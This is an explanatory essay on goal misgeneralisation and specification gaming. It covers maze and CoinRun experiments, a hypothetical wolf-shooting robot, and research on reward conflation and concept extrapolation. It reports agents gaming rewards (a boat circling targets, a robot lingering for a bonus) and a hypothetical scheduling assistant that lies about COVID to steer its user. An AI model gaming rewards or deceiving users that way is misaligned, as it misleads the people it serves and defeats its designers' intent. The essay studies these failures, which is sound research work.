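The experiment closest to a case of mistaken categories is a second maze test by Langosco and colleagues. The agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place in each maze, so it could not succeed by always heading for the same corner or in the same direction. The researchers then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to follow either the colour or the shape of its old target.

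In 102 trials, the agent took the yellow gem 89% of the time, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Training had never separated lines from yellow things, so the agent had learned the wrong category only if the designers wanted it to collect lines rather than yellow things. The researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation only on that condition.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the mazes as the agent received them and found a weakness in the test. The software shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. This erased the line in about half of the 100 mazes they sampled and the gem in about 20%. Objects that survived were one to four coloured pixels in size. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore call the original result "relatively weak". By the second definition,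 the mazes in which the red line had vanished should not count. Even in the others, the agent had little shape to recognise.

The researchers built a simpler version with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Their first agent again chose the yellow gem over the red line. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and the mazes it is trained on. Most of these agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference, though these still moved through the maze competently. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

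The proposed explanation lies in the separate red, green and blue layers of a picture. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red layer or the green one. If it relies on the green layer, it can't detect a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem, the only object it can detect. In tests on black backgrounds, the agents' choices between a red and a green line accounted for about 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. An observer would have described these agents as caring about colour rather than shape, when many had only learned to use one layer of the picture.

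That account leaves some results unexplained. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on black, where only one layer contained any signal, and expected no misgeneralisation. When those agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one, a competent agent, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who had tested only a handful of agents would probably have missed it.

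### Goals that outlast their training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a larger maze experiment that reversed the colour result. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

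Brown and Young connect this reversal with earlier evidence that their type of network tends to sort objects by shape. Image resolution may also matter, because each square of their maze covered 16 by 16 pixels, enough to distinguish a cross from a ring, whereas the objects in the 2022 test had often shrunk to a few pixels. The two experiments also differed in their networks and mazes, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which caused the reversal.

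The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent in situations that training had never covered. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's chance of choosing object A over object B as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two objects' scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This gives limited support to describing the agents as having goals, because an agent that reacted erratically to unfamiliar objects would not have such consistent preferences.

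Agents trained on a second object also kept favouring features of the first, even those the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the second object's new features. Brown and Young explain both effects with a small mathematical model in which every feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until the sum reaches a fixed level, and the values of the most noticeable features rise the most.

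In the fitted model, a cross had about twice the pull of either blue or red. Leaving aside some smaller terms, training on a blue cross therefore gives two thirds of the full value to "cross" and one third to "blue". If the agent then trains on a red cross, "cross" already supplies two thirds of the full value, so only one third remains to be learned. That third is also split two to one, so "red" gets one ninth, while "blue" keeps its one third. The agent would therefore favour a blue ring over a red one, even though its most recent reward came from a red object.

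If robots learn in a similar way, a robot first trained to chase anything near the sheep could keep some of that tendency after further training on wolves alone. The evidence for this is still thin. Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, which is a limitation because the seed had a large effect on Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the choices nearly as well, so order probably has only a modest effect.

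### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right past enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually without collecting the coin.

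The agent sometimes collects the coin by accident because it lies in the way. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training method and ten random seeds. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

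When Langosco's team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it in the test, and higher percentages helped further. In DeepMind's version, agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the test levels.

The error was harder to correct in the cheese maze. The researchers let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the upper right corner, and the mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner still works well when the cheese is nearby, whereas running to the end clearly fails when the coin is at the start of a level. If so, a few examples that sharply contradict the proxy are more useful than many that only weaken it slightly.

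The CoinRun agent could have learned to run to the right, or to run to the end wall, where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco's team made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right.

The same agent was trained using two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and in 950 test pictures the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the estimate. The two networks had learned different proxies, even though they had trained together on the same levels and the same reward. Someone who had examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

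### Keys, shields and trees

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying. The agent had learned to pursue a proxy, collecting keys, for its own sake, although it was only a step towards the intended goal.

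In these examples the researchers changed the environment, but in Monster Gridworld, by Shah and colleagues, the agent changes it by succeeding at its task. The agent moves on a grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

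One group of agents trained in 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields after they were no longer useful, and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. The failure was partial, since they still collected some apples. Collecting shields had never earned a reward in itself, and even the short games had included some apples. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

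In a related experiment, the agent kept learning throughout. It earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more points, but once it became skilled, it cleared the whole grid. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the cleared trees never grew back, so the agent could not recover through further learning.

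DeepMind's team also found the pattern in Gopher, a large language model that had not been trained with rewards. They showed it ten worked examples, each with questions about the values of two unknown letters followed by the answer to a sum. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generally produced the right number of questions. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer. All ten examples included questions, so they fitted the rule "ask at least once, then answer" as well as "ask for what you need".

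### Following the wrong leader

The agent that followed a misleading partner around coloured spheres is the most informative of the DeepMind examples, because nobody set out to produce that behaviour. Shah and colleagues came across it in earlier work on how agents learn from one another. The correct order for visiting the spheres changed from game to game, so the agent could avoid a difficult search by following a partner that knew it.

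In the test, the agent scored heavily negative because it was good at following and its partner was bad. Its score was far below that of an agent moving at random, and doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1, according to Shah and colleagues. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. That was a capability failure, and in this case it lowered the score much less.

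As well as using the reward, the training procedure taught the network to predict its partner's position, a common way to help a network learn useful features. This prediction task did not reward following the partner, but it may have made following easier to learn. Even a correct reward is therefore only one influence on what an agent learns.

### When should designers expect it?

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that they consider necessary:

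1. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it will tend to memorise sequences of moves and will fail through incompetence when anything changes.
2. There must be a proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new environment.

Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost any real task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies. But an agent trained under these conditions may still learn the intended goal, since that goal and the proxy both earn high reward in training. As with the wolf photographs, which one it learns depends on its bias. The researchers expect agents to learn the proxy when it rests on simpler features or brings rewards more often, as keys do compared with chests.

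Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that an agent can still learn a proxy goal when it conflicts with the intended goal in some training levels. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1, the worst is 0, and the two goals conflict in 1% of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly might score 0 in those levels, but its average would still be within 0.01 of the best. If training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best, it could stop at this one. In general, this can happen whenever the share of levels where the goals conflict is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

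The proof shows what can happen, but it doesn't account for the biases that determine what does happen. In CoinRun, the agents' behaviour changed considerably when just 2% of the training levels contradicted the mistaken goal. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training on a fixed mix of levels still produced goal misgeneralisation in their gridworlds. As a remedy, they propose minimax regret, which concentrates training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of optimal performance. A small percentage that works in one game therefore can't be used to predict how much variety another task needs.

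### How common is it?

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but they were never meant to measure how often. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and that such examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. The games by Langosco's team have the same limitation, since the researchers chose a proxy, made it reliable in training and then made it unreliable in testing. Shah's team suggest a better measure, which is to vary each feature that stayed fixed during training and count how many of these changes lead the system to pursue the wrong goal.

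Cases from outside the laboratory are hard to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it had trained mostly on innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" was always right. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers during training to put helpfulness first, so some of them may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the cause would be faulty feedback, not goal misgeneralisation. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings for such questions had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the matter open.

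They also list image classifiers that learned proxies by accident, including one that tended to predict pneumonia when an X-ray came from a hospital with sicker patients. Counting these would make goal misgeneralisation look much more common. But it is not clear that the classifiers belong on the list, because Langosco and colleagues consider it difficult to separate a classifier's goal from its capabilities.

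## Does a robot that shoots a husky have a wrong belief or a wrong goal?

A hunter who shoots a husky because he thinks it is a wolf has a false belief. If he knows it is a dog and shoots it anyway, he has the wrong goal. In a robot, "belief" can refer to the part that classifies the animal, and "goal" to the part that determines how the robot responds. Neither word implies that the robot has thoughts or feelings. Some robots do not have separate parts for these two jobs.

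### Three robots that fire the same shot

Imagine three robots, each of which shoots the husky as it trots down the snowy path towards the flock:

- The modular robot has a classifier and a separate planner. The classifier returned "wolf, 0.94", and the planner sends the robot after wolves and nothing else.
- The end-to-end robot is a single network that turns pixel values directly into movements of the wheels and trigger. Its makers trained it by trial and error, and no part of it has the job of naming the animal.
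- The dog-recognising robot has a classifier that returned "dog, 0.97" and a firing policy that shoots whatever approaches the sheep.

The makers could run three tests. They could fit every dog in the valley with a radio tag that sends the robot the message "dog". They could retrain the robot lightly on a few hundred examples of dogs in the snow near sheep, changing one part of the machine at a time. Or they could stage eight scenes that cover every combination of wolf or husky, snow or grass, and approaching or leaving. The robots' designs imply these results:

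| | Modular robot | End-to-end robot | Dog-recognising robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message "dog" | Holds fire | Has no input for the message | Fires |
| Light retraining | Can work on the classifier, but not on the planner | May work, but there are no separate parts to retrain | Can work on the firing policy, but not on the classifier |
| Eight scenes | Fires in the four with snow | Depends on what went along with wolves in training | Fires in the four where the animal approaches |

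Telling the modular robot that the animal is a dog saves the husky, because the message replaces the classifier's answer and the planner no longer has a target. The dog-recognising robot keeps firing, because its classifier had already identified the animal as a dog. The end-to-end robot would keep firing too, but that is little evidence about its goal, because it has no input for the message. Even if its makers added one, training would not have taught the robot to use it when deciding whether to fire.

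It is similarly unclear why the agent kept following a misleading partner around the coloured spheres when it could observe the negative reward. Following may have become its goal, or it may never have learned to treat a negative reward as a sign that its partner was wrong, because the partner was always right in training.

Retraining is most informative when the makers change only one part of the robot. The modular robot's planner receives the label "wolf" for both a wolf and a husky on snow, so no change to the planner can make the robot tell them apart.

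The end-to-end robot is the hardest to interpret. If it fires in the four snowy scenes, it behaves exactly like the modular robot. An observer could say that it mistakes everything on snow for a wolf or that it aims to shoot whatever stands on snow, and its behaviour in all eight scenes would fit both descriptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents posed the same problem, because a limit on which colours they could detect looked like a preference.

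### Where the definitions give a verdict

The dog-recognising robot clearly meets both definitions of goal misgeneralisation. It meets Shah's because it is capable of the intended goal but behaves consistently with a different one, shooting whatever approaches the sheep. It counts as capable because its classifier already tells dogs from wolves, and a little retraining would make the firing policy use the classifier's output. It meets the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because it earns low reward while driving, tracking and aiming much more like a system pursuing a goal than like an unoptimised device.

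Whether the modular robot has a wrong goal depends on which parts of it count as the system. The whole robot's behaviour is consistent with the goal of shooting whatever stands on snow, and this is goal misgeneralisation under Shah's definition if light retraining would correct it. The planner alone pursues the intended goal. The classifier alone resembles the one in the husky experiment, which Shah and colleagues list in an appendix as goal misgeneralisation, with detecting wolves as the intended goal and detecting snow as the learned goal.

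That entry is questionable. It lists only the classifier's ability to detect features of images, but the definition requires the capabilities needed for the intended task. The husky experiment included no retraining that could have tested whether the classifier had those capabilities. If the classifier was too simple to tell wolves from huskies by their anatomy, it failed because it lacked a capability.

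Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about classifiers, because they find capability and goal hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, they can roughly equate capability with understanding how the environment works and the goal with understanding what earns reward. When a mouse runs smoothly through a new maze to an empty corner, observers can judge its skill separately from its destination, but a classifier gives them only an answer to judge. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether such an answer is a malfunction or a correct use of patterns that people don't notice.

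The formula Langosco's team uses has a different problem with the end-to-end robot. It compares how well the goals of agents and the fixed rules of devices predict what a system does. The goal "shoot whatever stands on snow" and the rule "if something moves above a white strip, aim and fire" predict almost the same run, so the result depends on the weights researchers chose beforehand. Suppose they start with even odds between agents and devices, but give this rule ten times the weight among devices that the goal has among agents. If no other explanation fits the run, the probability that it came from an agent is 1 in 11.

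### Does the robot have a goal at all?

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* suggests a way to tell a goal from a fixed rule. He imagines his robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. A machine whose goal was to reduce blue in the world would destroy the projector. Alexander's robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram each time it enters the room, without effect.

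The makers could test the robot by standing a life-size photograph of a wolf, mounted on a board, in the snow on the farm. A robot that chose its actions by predicting their results, and could learn from what happened, would stop after several bullets had passed through the board. A robot with a fixed rule would fire until it ran out of ammunition. Stopping would be stronger evidence of planning than continued firing would be of a fixed rule, because a robot that planned but predicted badly might also keep firing.

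Alexander then gives his robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can learn what a hologram is, and after someone fits the colour-swapping lens, it can work out that the robot is shooting yellow things. The robot still fires its laser, because its program never consults the module. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it carries out its program without trying to maximise or minimise anything. The goal belonged to the people who commissioned the robot. If the farmer's robot works the same way, it has no goal that could be wrong.

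We can be confident of that conclusion for Alexander's robot because he describes its entire program in one paragraph. A large trained network is much harder to read, so its makers would have to investigate whether it follows a fixed rule or does something closer to planning.

Shah and colleagues avoid the dispute by using "goal" for a pattern in behaviour. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Under their definition, a system can have a goal without representing it internally or wanting to pursue it. It can also have several goals at once, and different goals in different settings. Alexander could therefore accept that his robot shows goal misgeneralisation without accepting that it wants anything. The drawback is that a goal inferred from the robot's behaviour in January may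 not predict its behaviour in June.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) mainly worry about goals inside the system. They describe a system as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. One of their examples is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models, which estimate the current situation, predict how each action will change it, and estimate the reward. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and uses those estimates to refine its plan.

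In a robot built like PlaNet, a wrong belief and a wrong goal would be faults in different parts of the machine. If the model of the situation represents the husky as a wolf, the belief is wrong. If that model represents it as a dog and the reward model gives a high value to shooting dogs, the goal is wrong.

A single network could develop similar parts without anyone designing them. Ngo and colleagues cite agents in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the results of their actions without being trained to. They call the extent of such hidden planning an open question and take no firm stance on how far existing networks have internal goals. They argue that such goals will become much more common, because planning uses limited data efficiently and developers will increasingly build systems that can plan. A network that has merely learned to fire at snow would not have such a goal.

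Even a planning robot may have no clear goal in the outside world. In a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai replaces Alexander's machine with one that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and plans to reduce the number of blue ones. He asks what this robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. Another reader points out that the robot could succeed by changing its camera so that less blue appears in the grid. The modular robot's planner likewise works only with animals the classifier has labelled "wolf". Whether its goal is to kill wolves depends on what that label means inside the machine.

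### What makes an inner state mean "wolf"?

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about brains. According to the simplest causal theory, an inner state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the best-known difficulty with this theory, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs cause a brain state in someone, and a fox in poor light causes it too. The person is mistaken about the fox if the state means "dog", but not if it means "dog or fox". Both animals cause the state, so its causes alone can't settle which meaning is right.

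The classifier's "wolf" output is ambiguous in the same way. If it means "wolf", the modular robot had a false belief and the right goal, but if it means "wolf, or husky on snow", the belief was true and the fault lay in the planner, which targets huskies on snow as well as wolves. The robot is built the same way and fires the same shot on either reading.

The broader reading has a weakness, because a state that means whatever triggers it can never be wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats the possibility of error as part of what makes something a representation.

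According to an influential reply that the philosopher Ruth Millikan helped develop, a state's meaning depends on its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with rabbits. Some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze, so these rabbits escape dogs more often and have more young. The function of these neurons is to register dogs, so they are in error when they fire at a fox.

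A robot has no such evolutionary history, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) recommends Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning and design. In this version, a state's meaning also depends on the parts of the system that use it. The classifier's output then plausibly means "wolf", because the makers adjusted the classifier to match labels for wolves and the planner uses the output to find wolves. Snow helped the classifier match those labels only because wolves stood on it. On this reading, the husky caused a false alarm.

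Fodor objected that functions don't settle meaning either. Rabbits that froze at anything resembling a dog would have survived just as well, so evolution may have favoured neurons that represent "dog lookalike" rather than "dog". Defenders reply that freezing helped rabbits only when the animal was a real dog, because the lookalikes don't eat rabbits. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses Fodor's objection when it applies these theories to AI.

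He had a separate objection to theories that fix a state's meaning during a period of learning. Suppose a student learns to recognise dogs, then mistakes a fox for one just after the lessons end. The same fox would have fooled the student just before they ended, so perhaps the student had learned "dog or fox" all along. The objection applies to the husky because the classifier would also have returned "wolf" if the makers had shown it the husky on the last day of training.

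The natural answer is that the teacher meant "dog". Fodor rejected this answer because he wanted to explain how thoughts get their meaning without relying on what someone else's thoughts mean. The robot's makers need not accept that restriction. They chose the labels, and they would have labelled the husky a dog.

Defining a network's meaning by its makers' purpose helps to identify the mistake, but not to predict what the robot will shoot next. Suppose a ski resort trained a network to detect animals on its slopes and happened to produce one identical to the wolf classifier. If function fixes meaning, responding to a husky is an error for the farm's network and a success for the resort's, although both would always give the same output. Landau and Keren discuss a more extreme case, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. Shea accepts that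 the copy's inner states would have no settled meaning at first, and would acquire one as it learned from its successes and failures.

On Fodor's own theory, by contrast, the "wolf" output of a classifier that relies entirely on snow appears to mean something like "snow". He proposed that a state means the cause on which all its other causes depend. Foxes trigger "dog" only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too. Similarly, wolves trigger the "wolf" output only because they stand on snow. If snow stopped triggering it, wolves would stop too, but if wolves moved onto grass, snow would still trigger it. The classifier learned to use snow because of wolves, but only the current dependence between causes matters in Fodor's theory. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

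In the end-to-end robot, researchers would first have to find an inner state to interpret. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proposes reading a state's meaning from its causal role. Researchers write a simple program for the task and look for a state in the network that has the same causal role as one of the program's variables. They then alter that state and check whether the output changes as the program predicts. If the network matches the program almost perfectly, they can describe the exceptions as misrepresentations. A program that fires at wolves might match the robot in nearly every training scene, which would make the husky an exception. But a program that fires at animals on snow could match just as well in training and also predict the shot at the husky, so the researchers would still have to choose whether the state means "wolf" or "animal on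 snow".

### What information can correct

The makers can decide how to repair the robot without settling what its inner states mean. Accurate information is enough to correct the modular robot. A radio tag, a call from the neighbour to someone who can override the classifier, or a better classifier would each stop the shot without any change to the planner. The dog-recognising robot already has the right information, but it will keep firing until someone changes the firing policy. Better recognition could make it pursue the wrong target more efficiently.

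Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant with the same kind of fault. It learned before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user, Alice, usually met her friends in restaurants, and it acquired the goal of booking restaurants rather than the places she preferred. During the pandemic, it keeps suggesting a restaurant even though it has the information that she wants a video call. Telling the assistant what she wants doesn't change its goal, so when she says she doesn't want to get sick, it tries to persuade her by falsely claiming that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

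Retraining may correct the end-to-end robot, but its makers have no label to overwrite and no separate firing policy to change, so they can't count on either repair in advance. If they want people to be able to correct the robot's mistakes on the farm, they have good reason to build recognition as a separate part and to check, before selling the robot, that changing "wolf" to "dog" stops it from firing.

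## What if the instruction itself draws the category wrongly?

A robot that could read an animal's whole genome from across a field would never mistake a husky for a wolf. It would still need someone to tell it what to shoot, and the order "kill wolves" would still go wrong.

Wolves and dogs can produce fertile offspring. A first-generation hybrid is half wolf. If it mates with a wolf, its pups average three quarters wolf, and if one of those pups also mates with a wolf, the next litter averages seven eighths. The robot can measure this fraction, but people have never agreed on how high it must be for an animal to count as a wolf.

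The farmer wants to keep the sheep alive, and "kill wolves" expresses that goal only roughly. Even if the robot identified wolves perfectly, the farmer would not want it to shoot every one. If the law protects the local pack, shooting one of its wolves is a crime. A wolf that crosses the far end of the valley twice a year and never touches a sheep is no threat. Meanwhile, stray dogs could kill twenty lambs in a night, and the robot would not shoot them because it would correctly identify them as dogs.

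### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have a standard example of this difficulty. In a 1958 essay, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that a general word has a core of settled cases surrounded by debatable ones. The word alone does not settle the debatable cases, so someone has to choose, for instance between a quiet park and the pleasure of children with toy cars.

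Lon Fuller replied in the same year with the example of a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that people consult a rule's purpose even when the word clearly applies. A protected wolf is like Fuller's truck because it is clearly a wolf but perhaps not one the instruction was meant to cover, whereas a hybrid, like Hart's roller skates, may not fit the word at all.

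Hart later borrowed the term "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, who had used it in 1945 for a feature of most concepts about the physical world. Waismann distinguished it from vagueness, which the makers could reduce by choosing a cut-off for "wolf", such as 90% wolf ancestry. Open texture would remain, because nobody can foresee every circumstance in which they might have to decide whether a word applies. One of Waismann's examples is an animal that seems to be a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. Similarly, the robot's makers could write rules for hybrids and protected packs and still not foresee a tame wolf that escapes from a wildlife park and wanders among the sheep.

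### What the farmer wishes and what the makers write down

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three objectives. The ideal specification is what the designers wish for. The design specification is what they write down and use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes the system's behaviour, and an observer has to infer it.

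Specification gaming arises when the written objective differs from the wish. Goal misgeneralisation arises when the behaviour differs from a written objective that was correct. Here is a wolf example of each:

| | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| The wish | Live sheep | Live sheep and no dead dogs |
| The written objective | One point for each dead wolf | Points for each wolf that threatens the sheep, and a large loss for shooting anything else |
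| The behaviour | Spares breeding wolves so that there are always more to shoot | Shoots whatever approaches the sheep |

Suppose the local pack has a breeding pair and four grown young. Shooting all six earns six points once. If the pair raises four more young every year, sparing the pair and shooting the young earns 40 points in ten years, while the farmer keeps losing lambs. A robot trained by trial and error in simulated ten-year runs could learn to do this without any cunning, because sparing the pair would score higher. In single-season runs, shooting the whole pack would score higher, so the same written reward can be harmless or harmful depending on how long each run lasts.

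The robot in the right-hand column recognised the husky as a dog and fired anyway, although its written reward would have penalised the shot.

Specification gaming has happened in real experiments. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a boat-racing game in which the designers wanted fast laps but rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. In a 1998 experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal learned to circle the goal without reaching it.

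### Paying for the means

In both cases the designers had rewarded progress towards the goal. Marklund and colleagues show how small such a reward can be and still ruin the result. Their example has three states, which translate easily to the farm:

- The robot is on patrol and no wolf is near. The reward is 0.
- The robot is facing a wolf at the fence. The reward is −1, because this drains the battery and frightens the sheep.
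- The robot has driven the wolf off. The reward is a large number, M.

At each step, the robot can move on or stay. If it moves on from patrol, it meets a wolf with a small probability, ε, and otherwise remains on patrol. If it moves on from the fence, it always drives the wolf off and then returns to patrol.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. In each cycle, a robot that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps on patrol, one at the fence and one driving the wolf off. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step. This is the best possible average. The extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives it as ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

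Now suppose the makers want to speed up training, so they give the robot 5 points for each step at the fence. If it always moves on, it collects 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step. If it stays at the fence, it collects 5 a step. A robot that maximises the written reward will therefore stay there facing the wolf for ever. Under the true reward it loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible average in this example. The makers gave only a twentieth as many points for a step at the fence as for driving the wolf off, and any bonus above 0.99 points would have had the same effect.

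The general result is about confusing reward with value. The value of a state is roughly how much more reward than average the robot can expect from that state onwards. Facing the wolf has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 points higher than that of patrolling, because the 100 points are only one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a written reward conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and starting point, it equals

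(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

for some β between 0 and 1. They prove that even a slight conflation is enough in their example. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, a large enough M and a small enough ε will make the robot stay at the fence. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, this happens once β is slightly above 0.02, a mixture that is nearly 98% true reward.

Makers could produce such a mixture without meaning to. A common method learns the reward from people's choices between short recordings of behaviour, assuming that people prefer the recording that contains more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. A farmer who compares a robot on patrol with one facing a wolf would probably choose the second, because the wolf is about to leave. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and the method has unlimited choices between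 single steps to learn from, it learns the value instead of the reward. With ε at 0.01, the robot then stays at the fence for any M above about 1.01.

A task is vulnerable when the robot can't often return to the states with high reward but can often return to states that can lead to high reward and have little of their own. The video game Montezuma's Revenge fits this description. The agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and collecting the key completes the level and ends the game. In an experiment from 2018, an agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This result fits the theory, but the proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real tasks.

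Rewarding progress can be safe if the makers do it carefully. A method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 gives the agent points for entering a promising state and takes them back when it leaves. The robot would then earn 5 points when it turned to face the wolf and nothing for staying there, so it would have no reason to linger. Another approach, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence of what the makers want rather than as a definitive statement of it.

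### Extending a concept when its features come apart

A corrected reward still won't cover the tame wolf from the wildlife park. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a system should be able to extend its concepts to cases its designers did not foresee, which he calls concept extrapolation. Episode 18 of the AXRP podcast (2022), an interview with him, gives the examples of extending the concept of mass after learning about special relativity, and of deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

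For the farmer's grandfather, a wolf was an animal with wolf ancestry that killed sheep and that he was free to shoot. As long as those features went together, he never had to decide which of them mattered. They do not all go together in hybrids, sheep-killing dogs or protected packs. Armstrong calls it model splintering when a change in circumstances breaks a concept that used to work.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address underspecification in the case where two features coincide in every labelled example. Their method, ACE, learns both. For snow and anatomy, it would work like this:

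1. Two classifiers train on the same labelled photographs, and both have to label them correctly.
2. Both classifiers also examine unlabelled pictures from the farm. ACE calculates how likely they are to disagree about each picture. If one gives a 0.6 chance of a wolf and the other 0.3, the chance that the first answers "wolf" and the second "dog" is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42.
3. ACE selects the pictures with the highest chance of disagreement and trains the classifiers to disagree about them more confidently. Over many rounds, one classifier should come to rely on snow and the other on anatomy.
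4. A person labels a few of the farm pictures, which reveals which classifier has learned the intended category.

The makers have to estimate the smallest share of farm pictures in which one feature appears without the other. If they have 1,000 pictures and assume a share of at least 10%, ACE by default selects 50 pictures for each of the two ways this can happen. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six collections of pictures or text. When they assumed a minimum of 10% and the true share was 10%, ACE did better than two similar methods, but its accuracy fell as the true share rose. When they assumed a minimum of 50%, it did best at true shares of 50% or more and poorly below that. The researchers also helped every method by using the correct test answers to match each classifier to a feature.

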